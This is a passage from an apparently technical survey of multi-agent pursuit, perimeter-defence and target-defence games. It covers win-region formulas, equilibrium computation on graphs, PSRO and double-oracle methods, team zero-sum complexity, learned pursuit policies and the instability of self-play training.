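If the gap between them is no longer than this, the attacker passes straight from one covered stretch to the next. The gap behind it has opened as fast as the gap in front has closed. The players are now in their starting arrangement, shifted round by one defender, so the chase can repeat for ever. If the attacker turns back, everyone else turns too and the gaps change in reverse.

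At the start, then, the loop consists of n covered stretches and n − 1 gaps, because the two defenders on either side of the attacker are touching. The longest perimeter that the team can hold is

C = nd + (n − 1)d · 2v / (v_a − v).

In this table d = v = 1, so the attacker's speed is also the speed ratio ν.

| Defenders | ν = 1.5 | ν = 2 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 13 | 9 |
| 7 | 31 | 19 | 13 |
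| 10 | 46 | 28 | 19 |

Five defenders can hold a perimeter 13 defender widths long against an attacker twice as fast as they are, but it takes seven against one three times as fast. Each extra defender adds d(ν + 1) / (ν − 1) to the length the team can hold, where d is a defender's width and ν is the attacker's speed divided by the defenders' speed. This is 5 widths at ν = 1.5 and 2 at ν = 3. Against an extremely fast attacker, each extra defender adds little more than its own width, so the defenders have to stand almost side by side.

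The formula can also be used to compare adding members with adding speed. Five defenders hold 9 against an attacker three times as fast. Doubling their number raises this to 19, and doubling their speed raises it to 21. Against an attacker nine times as fast, the five hold only 6. Doubling their number then gives 12.25, while doubling their speed gives about 7.3. For a team of five, the two options are equally good when the attacker is about 3.2 times as fast (ν ≈ 3.2). At lower ratios, doubling speed is better, because slightly faster defenders can close much longer gaps.

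All this assumes that the defenders are identical, turn instantly, always know where the attacker is and start with the right spacing. An attacker who starts farther out does no better against such a team, since it loses sideways speed whenever it turns towards the wall. The argument would not hold for two attackers, because the defenders might have to run in both directions at once.

*Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for several attackers that are faster than the defenders. The defenders outnumber the attackers and form a ring around the target in advance, with each guarding one sector. Attackers who run straight for the target keep the same bearing all the way, so the defenders can use the bearings to estimate how crowded each direction is. They pass this estimate from neighbour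 to neighbour and shift the sector boundaries until the load is even. If the attackers' bearings are far enough apart and the settings are suitable, no sector contains more than one attacker, and the team game splits into one-on-one games without a central planner.

In simulations, slower defenders intercepted faster attackers this way. But the equilibrium in each duel is for a score based on distances and effort, which is easier to compute than who wins. It therefore doesn't give a win region like the one from the perimeter formula.

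### Equal speeds or a mixture

Otte and Groß gave every defender the same speed. Adler, Mickelin and colleagues asked in *The Role of Heterogeneity in Autonomous Perimeter Defense Problems* (2022) how two defenders should divide a fixed total speed. In their model, each attack strikes one point of a circular perimeter at one moment, and a defender stops it by being there at that moment. The perimeter has length 1, so no two points are more than 0.5 apart along it. The attacks can't react to the defenders, so this is more a scheduling problem than a chase.

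If the defenders know every attack in advance, an algorithm can find the best schedule. Averaged over 200 random sequences of 25 attacks, a fast and a slow defender with well-chosen speeds let through fewer attacks than two equal defenders with the same total speed. The best split of speed between the fast and slow defenders stayed nearly constant over a wide range of total speeds. The unequal pair probably did better because a planner who knows every attack can give the slow defender a run of attacks that lie close together and send the fast one on the long trips.

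The result reverses when the defenders see only the next attack, one unit of time ahead. In 10,000 simulated sequences, sharing the speed equally or giving it all to one defender worked better than splits in between.

For this short warning, the authors also prove exactly which teams can never be beaten by attacks at unit intervals. With v₁ for the faster defender's speed and v₂ for the slower one's, a team can hold for ever if

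v₁ ≥ 1/2 or v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 1,

and otherwise some sequence of at most six attacks gets one through. The first condition is easy to see, because a defender with speed 1/2 can reach any point before the next attack.

The second comes from a trap. Two attacks strike opposite points of the circle, one after the other. If v₁ is below 1/2, no single defender can stop both, so each must take one. Suppose the slower defender takes the later attack. The next attack strikes just out of its reach, so the faster defender has to go there. The one after that strikes just out of the faster defender's reach, on its far side. The slower defender has had two steps to run round the circle the other way, covering 2v₂. It arrives in time only if v₂, v₁ and 2v₂ add up to at least the whole circle, so the team needs v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 1. If the slower defender instead takes the earlier of the two opposite attacks, a mirror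 image of the trap, placed before the pair, catches the team, so the full sequence has six attacks.

Two defenders with speeds of 0.25 each can therefore hold for ever, and so can one defender with speed 0.5. A team with speeds of 0.375 and 0.125 has the same total but reaches only 0.75 in the second condition, and an opponent can breach it. A team with speeds of 0.4 and 0.2 does hold, but its total is 0.6.

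The proof covers only perfect defence. The finding that mixtures do worse on average comes from simulations, which assume that a team stops the current attack if it can and then gets as far apart as possible. Adler and colleagues prove that spreading out is right for a team that always stops what it can. They also prove that stopping the current attack is always right when few attacks remain, and conjecture that this holds for any number of attacks.

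### Attackers who come one at a time

An attacker that gets caught can still leave the defender badly placed for the next one, and Pourghorban and Maity (2025), in *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments*, worked out how much this hurts the defender. The target is a slice of a circle with radius 6, and the field extends the slice outwards by another 8. In their main simulation the slice is 120 degrees wide and ν is 0.85. Attackers enter at random points on the outer edge, each one as soon as the last has been caught or has got through. Each runs straight for the centre until it notices the defender, which it can do only within a distance of 1. The defender can see attackers anywhere on the field.

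Attackers always notice the defender at the same distance, so the Apollonius circle always has the same radius, about 3.06. An attacker whose circle overlaps the target gets in, and one whose circle reaches the outer edge can escape. The defender catches all the others, but they choose where on the circle this happens, and each picks the point that gives the defender the worst chance against the next attacker. The circle is more than 6 across on a field only 14 deep, so this choice can make the next attacker much harder to stop.

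The defender can respond by choosing when, and from which side, to let the attacker notice it. Ideally it would pick the moment when its worst point on the circle is as good for it as possible. That search takes too long during a game, so the defender considers only moments when the circle just touches the target. This keeps the defender close to the centre, but it sometimes passes up an attacker it could have caught.

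From the centre the defender can catch any attacker. After a catch it is somewhere else, and it catches the next one with some probability p. If it sees that it cannot, it runs back to the centre and is certain to catch the one after. Treat p as fixed for a moment. Each cycle then consists of one certain catch followed by a run of attackers that ends with a miss, or 1 + 1/(1 − p) attackers on average with one miss among them. In the long run the defender catches a fraction

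1 / (2 − p)

of all attackers. Even a defender who never managed two catches in a row would stop half of them.

In the real game, p depends on where the last catch happened. Its worst and best possible values, about 0.42 and 0.76, bound the catch rate between 63.48% and 80.96%. The average catch rate in 100 simulated runs of 200 attackers each was 72.11%. A defender who would catch any lone attacker when starting from the centre therefore misses more than a quarter of them when they arrive in a queue.

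Slowing the attackers to ν = 0.8 helped the defender more than shortening their sight from 1 to 0.9, whatever the width of the slice. Pourghorban and Maity also tried a defender that uses pure pursuit and an attacker that flees once it notices the defender. The pure pursuer did far worse than their own defender, and worst against the fleeing attacker. They call their pair of strategies equilibrium-like because neither side gained by switching to the alternative, but they tried only one alternative on each side, which is weak evidence that nothing better exists.

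### Attackers who get in the way

Attackers who are on the field together can also cooperate. *Guarding a Target Area from a Heterogeneous Group of Cooperative Attackers* (2024) gives equilibrium strategies for one defender against unequal attackers who work together. A second defender makes it possible for one attacker to deliberately run into a defender who is chasing another attacker.

Das, Rostobaya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Roles against Assignment Based Policies in Two vs Two Target Defense*, studied two defenders protecting a single point on an open field from two attackers. A catch takes both players out of the game. The defenders win if they catch both attackers before either reaches the target, and otherwise the attackers win. When the defenders win, the payoff is the closest distance either attacker got to the target. The usual defence computes this distance for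 each possible one-on-one duel, then picks the pairing whose worse duel keeps the attacker farthest from the target.

In their example ν is 2/3 and the target is at (0, 0). The attackers start at (−0.9, 0.7) and (−1.2, 0.4), the defenders at (−1.5, 0.7) and (−1.7, 0.3). If everyone plays the one-on-one strategies, the defenders win, and the leading attacker gets within 0.096 of the target. But the second attacker can instead block the first defender, whose path to the leading attacker passes close by. It can reach that path at (−1.24, 0.59) before the first defender gets there and before its own pursuer catches it. The first defender then catches it, and both are out. Because the remaining defender has been chasing the second attacker, the leading attacker reaches the target just ahead of that defender.

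The sacrifice works only because each defender can make just one catch. The blocker meets the defender on the path the defender was already taking, so a defender who could continue after a catch would lose no time. Das and colleagues give conditions under which the sacrifice is sure to work. They also give a second version, in which the leading attacker changes its play too and runs straight at the target. Its pursuer then follows a curved path, which the blocker has to compute in advance.

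Pairing each defender with an attacker therefore no longer guarantees a win, because the team can lose even when each defender could beat its own attacker. Shishika's perimeter game avoids this problem because its defenders never leave the wall, so a defender who can keep an attacker off the wall can also keep it away from teammates. On an open field, an attacker that can't reach the target may well be able to reach a defender.

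The result is less informative about how well defenders could do if they expected a block. The conditions assume that defenders stick to their pairing until the collision, but a team that saw the blocker coming could swap attackers or steer round it. Das and his co-authors leave open the question of the best play for both sides.

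## Equilibria that must be computed

Most pursuit games have no formula for the barrier, but a computer can find an exact solution if the number of possible positions is finite and not too large. Researchers usually ensure this by replacing the open field with a graph, a set of points joined by lines, such as the junctions and streets of a town. At each step, all players simultaneously move to a neighbouring point or stay put. The solution is exact for the graph, but the graph only roughly represents the town.

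### Working backwards from capture

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, solve a chase in which a team of pursuers hunts one evader on a graph. The chase has no target, so the pursuers are the attackers, and they win once half of them are next to the evader. The algorithm gives each arrangement of the players a number, which is how many steps the pursuers need against the best possible evasion:

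1. Give the number 0 to every arrangement in which the pursuers have already won, and put these arrangements in a queue.
2. Take the first arrangement out of the queue and call its number d. Find the points from which the evader could have moved here. Keep those from which every move open to the evader leads to a number no higher than d, given where the pursuers now stand. (An arrangement without a number counts as higher.)
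3. For each point kept, go through the ways the pursuers could have reached their present positions. If the earlier arrangement has no number yet, give it d + 1 and put it at the back of the queue.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

Suppose a pursuer chases an evader on a street with junctions 1 to 5 and wins by getting within one junction. A table records how many moves the pursuer needs to win from each pair of positions if the evader plays its best. With the evader at 5, a pursuer at 3 needs one move, because stepping to 4 wins wherever the evader goes. A pursuer at 2 needs two moves, and a pursuer at 1 needs three. Once the table is full, the pursuer picks the move whose worst outcome has the lowest number, and the evader picks the move whose worst outcome has the highest.

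The algorithm leaves some entries in the table blank. One is for two players at opposite corners of a square of four junctions, where each can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay. The evader remains out of reach only if it makes the same choice as the pursuer, so an evader who can predict the pursuer stays free for ever. But a pursuer who picks among the three options at random, with equal probability, catches the evader two times out of three at every step. Moving at random is the equilibrium for both sides, and the algorithm can't find it because it considers only strategies without randomness.

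Lu and his co-authors prove that the table gives an exact Nash equilibrium whenever the game has one in which nobody randomises. *R2PS*, the follow-up paper by Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), shows that, in general, the table is exact for an evader who sees the pursuers' move before choosing its own. Against such an evader, the pursuers can force a capture within d steps from an arrangement numbered d, but can never force one from an arrangement left blank.

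Each arrangement enters the queue at most once, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of arrangements, whereas an older method could need up to the square of that number. But with n points and m pursuers there are n^(m+1) arrangements, because each extra player multiplies the total by n. A map with 200 junctions has 8 million arrangements for two pursuers, 1.6 billion for three and about 13 quadrillion for six. On a graph of 500 points, filling the table takes about ten seconds for two pursuers and can take hours for three.

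A better algorithm won't remove this growth. Goldstein and Reingold proved in 1995 that deciding whether the pursuers can always catch the evader is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. The table must also be recomputed whenever a street closes. For larger teams, Lu and colleagues give up an exact solution for the whole team and split the pursuers into groups of two or three, each of which plays its own exact strategy.

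### Growing a game from a few strategies

Sometimes even one side's strategies are too many to list. The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, exploits the fact that an equilibrium often uses only a few of them. It keeps a short list of strategies for each side and lengthens the lists only when a new strategy would pay:

1. Work out the payoff for every pair of strategies on the two lists.
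2. Solve this small table as a zero-sum game. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, does this quickly and gives a mixed strategy for each side.
3. For each side, search all its strategies, including those not on the list, for a best response to the opponent's mixture. The search procedure is the "oracle" of the name.
4. Add the best responses to the lists and go back to the start. If both were already there, stop.

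If each side has finitely many strategies, the lists can't grow for ever, so the method must stop. When it does, neither side has a better reply anywhere in the full game, so the two mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of that game too. Before it stops, the attacker's best response shows the most the defender can concede with its current mixture, and the defender's best response shows the least the attacker can earn with its current mixture. The value of the full game lies between these two amounts.

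In a pursuit game, a strategy is a whole policy, and no one can search all policies exactly. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO; Lanctot et al., 2017) replaces the exact search with reinforcement learning. It trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the current mixture, then fills in the new row or column of the payoff table by playing simulated games. If each trained policy is within ε of a true best response, the result is within ε of an equilibrium. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, so researchers call the result an empirical equilibrium.

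### Choosing what the defenders see

*Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) applies the method to choosing which parts of the map each defender can see. Attackers try to reach flags on a graph, and defenders try to tag them first. Every defender follows one fixed rule, but before the game the defence can hide part of the map from each of them. A defender ignores hidden points and never walks on them, so hiding points changes what it does without changing the rule.

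The smallest example has one attacker, one defender and one flag on a grid of 12 points. The defender steps towards the nearest attacker it can see and stands still if it sees none. The attacker chooses one of three rules: take the shortest path to the flag, head for the flag while keeping its distance from the defender, or look five steps ahead and weigh the flag against the danger. If the defender can see the whole grid, the shortest-path and evasive rules score every time, and the look-ahead rule never does.

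The run started with the full view for the defender and the evasive rule for the attacker. It then went through the following payoffs, in captures:

| Defender's view | Evasive attacker | Shortest-path attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full map | 1 | 1 |
| View 1 | 0 | 1 |
| View 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Views 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

View 1 is a best response to the evasive attacker, but by then the attacker's oracle had added the shortest-path rule, which still scored, so the equilibrium value of the small game stayed at 1 capture. View 2 stopped the shortest path but let the evasive attacker through again, so both sides mixed evenly and the value fell to 0.5. Later the defence found two views that stop both rules, and the value fell to 0. Views 1 and 3 hide the attacker at a critical moment, so the defender waits where it is and is better placed to tag the attacker.

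A 12-point map with one defender has at most 4,096 views. A 200-point map with two defenders has at most 2^400, so the defence's oracle is a neural network that removes points one at a time and receives a reward based on the simulated game. Nobody can check directly how close its views come to the best ones, except when the payoff is 0, because the defence can't do better than no captures.

On street maps with two attackers and two defenders, Frost and colleagues tried ten random sets of starting positions and flags for each case. The table gives average captures out of a possible two.

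| Map and defenders' rule | Full view | Random views | Computed views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points, chase the nearest attacker | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 100 points, patrol near the flags | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 200 points, patrol near the flags | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

In one of the 200-point cases the payoff fell from 2 to 0, but the average gain was smaller, and in some cases the method found no improvement. Hiding points at random didn't help, so the gain depends on which points are hidden.

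These equilibria are computed against only the attacking rules on the list. Zero captures means that none of the three known rules can score, but an attacker with a fourth might. There is some reason to expect this, because in the 200-point case each attacking rule added to the list got the largest share of the next mixture. This suggests that the views had suited only the rules they were made for.

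### Two defenders and one coin

In each game so far, one decision-maker has chosen for the whole team. In the table for the graph chase, the pursuers are one player who picks a joint move, and a central planner picks the defenders' views. Team members who choose separately face another problem, which a modified two-gate game illustrates.

Suppose an attacker picks one of two gates, and only two defenders together can stop it. The defenders choose their gates without seeing the attacker's choice or each other's. If each tosses its own coin to choose a gate, both are at the attacked gate with probability 1/2 × 1/2, so they stop 1/4 of attacks. If they toss one shared coin and go to the same gate, they stop 1/2.

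No other way of randomising separately does better. If the defenders go to gate 1 with probabilities a and b, they stop an attack on gate 1 with probability ab and an attack on gate 2 with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The product of these probabilities is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The attacker will pick the gate with the smaller probability.

Separate choices also lead to bad equilibria. If both defenders always guard gate 1 and the attacker always goes to gate 2, every attack succeeds. Yet this is a Nash equilibrium, because a defender who moves to gate 2 alone stops no attacks. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, but here the defenders stop a quarter of attacks in one equilibrium and none in another.

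Von Stengel and Koller (1997) proposed choosing the team-maxmin equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium that is best for the team when its members randomise separately. In the example, it stops 1/4. The correlated version, which stops 1/2, lets the team agree on a plan beforehand and use a shared random signal that the opponent can't see. Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, list cases in which a shared signal isn't available, such as when the opponents can see it too or when players don't know in advance who is on their side.

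The order of commitment also matters. If the attacker had to reveal its probabilities first, the defenders could always stop at least half of the attacks by both going to the gate it favours, without randomising. If the defenders have to reveal theirs first and they randomise separately, they can guarantee stopping only a quarter. These two numbers differ, so the game has no single value, and exploitability measured from the value has no clear meaning for such a team.

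### Why separate players are hard to solve

For one player against one, linear programming finds an equilibrium in a time that grows moderately with the size of the game. For larger teams whose members randomise separately, researchers have established how hard the problem is by comparing it with others:

| Teams | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | Efficient (linear programming) |
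| Two or more against one | CLS-complete |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete |

CLS is a class of problems that includes finding a point where gradient descent stops. PPAD is a larger class that includes finding a Nash equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the complete problems of either class.

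Kalogiannis and colleagues proved in 2023 that the two-team problem is at least as hard as anything in CLS. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proved a stronger hardness result for three against three, but only for symmetric equilibria, in which both teams play alike. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) settled the general case by showing that even two against two is PPAD-complete. Finding an equilibrium is therefore as hard as in a general game, even though the two teams' interests are exactly opposed. Finding an approximate equilibrium is just as hard if the permitted error must shrink as the game grows. Whether a fixed error makes the problem easier is still open.

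These results are worst-case, so a particular pursuit game may be easy to solve. They also concern Nash equilibria, in which players randomise independently. A team that sees the whole game and shares a source of randomness can act as one player, though it then has more joint moves to consider. If teammates must randomise independently, their best strategy is the team-maxmin equilibrium, which is NP-hard to find.

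### Gradient methods that move away from the answer

Agents that keep adjusting their strategies towards a higher payoff can fail to reach an equilibrium, as they do in a small game built by Kalogiannis and colleagues. Two teams of two play matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and a team agrees if its members choose the same. If both teams agree, team A wins 1 when the teams' choices match and loses 1 when they don't. If only one team agrees, it wins an amount ω between 0 and 1 from the other. If neither agrees, nobody wins anything.

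The only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins separately. To see why learning moves away from it, let team A's players choose heads with probabilities 1/2 + a₁ and 1/2 + a₂, and team B's with 1/2 + b₁ and 1/2 + b₂. Working through the cases, team A's expected payoff is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) + 2ω(a₁a₂ − b₁b₂).

Write a for a₁ + a₂ and b for b₁ + b₂, the total lean of each team towards heads. If every player keeps shifting its probability in the direction that helps its own team, the leans change at the rates

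da/dt = 2b + 2ωa,  db/dt = −2a + 2ωb.

The terms 2b and −2a make the two leans circle round the equilibrium, as team A tries to match and team B tries not to. The terms with ω push outwards. If one player leans towards heads, its teammate gains by leaning the same way, because agreement pays. Together they give

d(a² + b²)/dt = 4ω(a² + b²),

so the distance from the equilibrium grows exponentially, however close to it the players start, until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

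The calculation above covers plain gradient descent-ascent with very small steps. Kalogiannis and his co-authors prove that the method also fails with steps of ordinary size, as do three refinements: optimistic gradient descent-ascent, optimistic multiplicative weights and the extra-gradient method. If the players start at random, each of the four methods has zero probability of converging. Averaging the strategies over time doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments on a modified version of the game, the averages converged to points that were not equilibria.

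One modified method does converge. Each player keeps a slowly changing estimate of the equilibrium, and a feedback term pulls the player's strategy towards that estimate. The proof assumes that the game satisfies a condition near the equilibrium and that the players start close to it. The strength of the pull must also suit the game.

Anagnostides and colleagues see their hardness result as an explanation for these failures. A simple learning rule that always reached an equilibrium quickly would also solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly. The hardness result still allows for slow convergence, but the matching-pennies proof shows that the methods don't converge at all in that game. That proof assumes that players know their exact gradients and that the game lasts one step. Agents in pursuit games act over many steps and learn from noisy samples, so experiments are needed to find out whether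 their training also cycles.

### One policy for many maps

Even when exact play can be computed, it applies only to the map it was computed for. Lu and his co-authors use it to guide training in a method they call Equilibrium Policy Generalization (EPG). They filled in the table for each of 152 graphs made from computer-generated dungeon maps, then trained a single neural network to play the pursuers on all of them, always against the exact evader. This evader has few weaknesses, so the pursuers can't do well by learning to exploit one particular opponent.

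A strong evader also slows learning, because untrained pursuers rarely win. Training therefore adds a second signal that rewards the network for giving high probability to the move the exact pursuers would make. Without this signal, training was less efficient, and with this signal alone and no game reward, the policy was clearly worse. The network describes each point by its shortest-path distance to every player. Replacing these distances with map coordinates sharply reduced performance on new maps.

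They tested the learned policy on ten unseen maps, including a ten-by-ten grid, the board of the game Scotland Yard and the streets around several landmarks. To win, one of two pursuers had to get next to the exact evader within 128 steps. Exact pursuers always succeed on these maps. The learned pursuers succeeded in 85% of games on average, and in 60% to 100% depending on the map. Pursuers that took the shortest path to the evader succeeded in 27% of games on average, and in 14% or less on six of the ten maps. With six pursuers, three of whom had to be next to the evader, the learned policy succeeded in 85% to 100% of games.

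To look for weaknesses in the learned pursuers, the paper also trains a new evader against them on each test map. On the map of the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, the pursuers caught this evader in 76% of games, compared with 66% for the exact evader. The new evader therefore missed weaknesses that the exact one exploits, so the 66% is the better guide to how exploitable the pursuers are.

The learned pursuers did better than the teacher on some graphs. Like the square with four junctions, these graphs have arrangements from which pursuers who don't randomise can't force a capture. On one highly connected graph, the learned pursuers, which randomise, caught the exact evader in 44% of games, compared with 10% for the pursuers from the table.

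The same approach works with exits, though less cleanly. The evader becomes the attacker and wins by reaching one of eight exits, which five pursuers defend. No exact table exists for this game, so the teacher is a rule that assigns pursuers to the exits they can reach in time. On two maps not used in training, the learned policy succeeded in 64% and 65% of games. Grasper, an earlier method that trains on the map being tested, matched this on only one of the two and needed ten minutes of further tuning to do so. The comparison is approximate because Lu and his co-authors could not reproduce Grasper's rule for excluding one-sided starting positions and used their own.

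### Pursuers who see two steps ahead

EPG assumes that everyone sees everything. In *R2PS*, the pursuers know where the evader starts, but after that they see it only when it is within two steps of one of them. The evader sees the whole map and moves after the pursuers at each step.

The pursuers keep a list of the points where the evader could be. At each step they add all the neighbours of those points and remove any they see are empty. They can then use the exact table to prepare for the worst point on the list. Pursuers using this method caught the exact evader in 24% to 73% of games on the ten maps. Alternatively, they can give each point a weight, assuming that the evader moves at random, and minimise the average number of steps. With this method they caught the evader in 36% to 94% of games and did better on every map. Preparing for the worst point makes pursuers too cautious when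 the list is long, and they tend to stay at certain points. Once the pursuers could see more than five steps, the averaging method always succeeded.

The network took this list as an extra input and trained on 300 graphs, half of them real street maps. Against the exact evader, it succeeded in 20% to 100% of games on the ten test maps. It did better on nine of the ten than PSRO pursuers that had trained for ten rounds on the test maps themselves.

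A challenger trained specifically against the new pursuers was much harder to catch. The pursuers' success rate fell from 95% to 27% at Times Square, from 95% to 31% at the Sydney Opera House, and from 38% to 10% on the Hollywood Walk of Fame. The exact evader's strategy is computed for pursuers that see everything, so it has no reason to hide, whereas the challenger could learn to hide. The authors describe their policy as robust in the worst case, but on half of the maps it caught the challenger in less than a third of games. Part of the difficulty is that the pursuers update their list as if the evader moved at random. When they were given the challenger's actual policy for this update, their success rate on the Bund in Shanghai rose from 23% to 54%.

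The learned policy's clearest advantage is speed. On a graph of 2,065 points, it picks a move in about 0.01 seconds, while recomputing the table takes 139 seconds.

### A formula in place of the chase

The exact solution that guides training can also be a formula. In Das, Dorothy and colleagues (2026), *Game-Theory-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Border Defense*, an attacker starts near the top of a unit square and runs straight down towards the border, which is the bottom edge. The defenders don't know where it is until it comes within their sensing range. Until then the game is a search, which has no known solution. Afterwards all the players can see each other, and the height of the Apollonius circle's lowest point is how far from the border a good defender can catch the attacker.

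Each training game therefore ends as soon as a defender detects the attacker, and the team receives that height as its reward. With several defenders, the attacker can safely reach only the area where all the circles overlap, and a short numerical calculation finds its lowest point. The team learns to search in a way that leaves it well placed when the search ends, without having to practise the chase.

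The defenders were 3.33 times as fast as the attacker, so ν was 0.30. A single defender trained this way reached an average reward of 0.605, compared with 0.545 for one that had to learn both the search and the chase. For three defenders, the averages were 0.745 and 0.626. These averages are not strictly comparable, because the formula assumes perfect pursuit, while ordinary training scores the pursuit the team has learned.

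A test of 1,000 games with three defenders gives a fairer comparison, because it applies the formula to both teams at the moment of detection. The team trained with the formula detected 67.1% of attackers and the other team 45.2%. Among the games with a detection, the median payoff was 0.768 for the first team and 0.701 for the other. (An attacker that nobody detects earns the team nothing, and no catch earns more than 1, so a team with a 67.1% detection rate can't average 0.745. The training averages must come from different conditions or a different way of counting.)

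The attacker doesn't learn in this study. Until it is detected, it always runs straight down, which makes sense for an attacker that can't see the defenders and knows nothing about how they search. An attacker that had faced these defenders before might start where they seldom look. The trained search is therefore a good response to this one attacker strategy, and the equilibrium covers only the chase after detection.

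### A target who gives the lead

In the target-attacker-defender game, the aircraft and its defending missile act as one player. *Hierarchical Defense in Leader-Defender-Attacker Games* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the protected player and its defender separate goals. The protected player, called the leader, tries to reach a supply point and avoid the attacker. The defender tries to intercept the attacker and stay near the leader. The attacker tries to reach the leader and avoid the defender. Each player minimises its own cost function, so the game is not zero-sum.

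The authors call their solution a nested equilibrium. It combines two conditions:

- For any given attacker strategy, the defender plays its best response to the leader, and the leader chooses its own strategy knowing how the defender will respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium.
- The attacker plays its best response to the strategies of the leader and the defender, as in a Nash equilibrium.

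The solution works backwards from the end, like the table for the graph chase, but it does not need a list of positions. Each agent's next position and velocity depend linearly on its current ones and its acceleration, and the costs are sums of squared distances, speeds and efforts. The remaining cost is therefore always a quadratic function of the agents' positions and velocities, and the computer only has to update its coefficients at each step by solving a set of linear equations. If those equations have a unique solution at every step, each agent's best move is a linear function of all the agents' positions and velocities.

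The drawback of this convenience is that the costs cover a fixed number of steps, even if somebody wins earlier. A capture, interception or arrival ends the simulation, but the agents plan as if the game continued. The paper's "winning regions" are also weaker than the win regions of earlier sections. They contain the starts from which an agent wins when all three follow the computed rules, with no guarantee against an opponent who does something else.

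In simulations the agents plan H steps ahead, make the first move and then plan again. Over the same 50 random starts, the results depended heavily on H:

| Steps planned ahead | Leader wins | Defender wins | Attacker wins | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5 | 32% | 46% | 22% | 0% |
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 0% |
| 15 | 26% | 24% | 50% | 0% |
| 25 | 30% | 24% | 46% | 0% |

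Between 5 and 25 steps, the attacker's share of wins more than doubles, although the players' speeds and accelerations stay the same. Beyond 20 steps, the shares hardly change. Guo and colleagues compared their rules with a version in which the leader ignores how the defender will respond. With H = 5, accounting for that response lowered the leader's cost and raised the attacker's in all 50 runs, while the defender's cost sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They compared only costs, so the result does not show how many more games the leader and defender would win.

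## Does training against a learning opponent settle down?

Lu and colleagues trained their pursuers against an exact evader, which always plays the same way. In most pursuit simulations, both sides start untrained and learn from each other. This needs no exact solution, but each side then practises against an opponent that keeps changing.

### Why the problem keeps changing

Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, explain the difficulty of training against a learning opponent. The result of an agent's action depends partly on what the opponent does, so the opponent's policy is effectively part of the agent's environment. That environment changes whenever the opponent learns, even though the rules of the game stay fixed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

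In the two-gate game with the stronger attacker (s₁ = 0.6, s₂ = 0), suppose the defender splits evenly between the gates. The attacker then learns to prefer gate 1. If the defender responds by always guarding gate 1, attacks succeed only 60% of the time there but always succeed at gate 2, so the attacker's preference for gate 1 is no longer correct.

Hammar and Stadler compared training against fixed and learning opponents in a game without a chase, in which an attacker tries to break into the most important of a defender's computers before being detected. When one side followed a fixed rule, the other side's training settled quickly, after about 500 updates for the attacker. When both sides learned, the attacker's win rate levelled off after about 1,000 updates in two of the three networks they tried. In the third, which started with weak defences, it swung back and forth by growing amounts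 over 10,000 updates. They had tried to prevent such swings by drawing some of the opponents from a pool of earlier policies, but that wasn't enough in this network. These results are averages over five runs.

Agents that trained against a fixed opponent learned to do the same thing every time, although this was only mostly true of the defenders. When two learning agents settled, each had learned to choose at random among several actions, as the players at the two gates must.

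### Going round the two gates

If each player at the gates simply plays its best response to the opponent's latest choice, and they take turns to adjust, they go round in a circle:

| Attacker | Defender | Attacks that succeed | Who gains by moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | Gate 1 | 60% | Attacker, to gate 2 |
| Gate 2 | Gate 1 | 100% | Defender, to gate 2 |
| Gate 2 | Gate 2 | 0% | Attacker, to gate 1 |
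| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | 100% | Defender, to gate 1 |

The last move brings the players back to the first row. Over a full cycle, each player spends half its time at each gate, and 65% of attacks succeed. The equilibrium share for gate 1 is 5/7, or about 71%, so these players don't reach it even on average.

They do better if each responds to everything the opponent has done so far, a method called fictitious play. If the defender has guarded gate 1 in a fraction q of past rounds, an attack there would have succeeded with probability 1 − 0.4q, and an attack on gate 2 with probability q. The attacker therefore goes to gate 1 as long as q is below 5/7. By the same reasoning, the defender goes to gate 1 once the attacker has been there more than 5/7 of the time. Suppose that both start at gate 1 and that a player with nothing to choose between the gates repeats its last choice. Working through the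 rounds gives these shares:

| Rounds played | Attacker's share at gate 1 | Defender's share at gate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 40% |
| 100 | 68% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 68% |

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The convergence is slow and uneven, as the defender's column shows. *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (2025) cites a similar result by Wibisono and colleagues for players who take turns adjusting their strategies. These players' average strategies are within ε of an equilibrium, where ε depends on their average regret, roughly how much more each would have scored per round with the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

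Meanwhile, the players' choices keep cycling, and each cycle takes longer than the one before. From round 768 to round 886, both go to gate 1 every time. If the game stopped in round 800, the defender's current rule would be to always guard gate 1, which loses to any attacker at gate 2. Similarly, a neural network saved at the end of training corresponds to the latest choice and may be much worse than the average. Playing the average requires keeping the old networks and picking one at random before each game.

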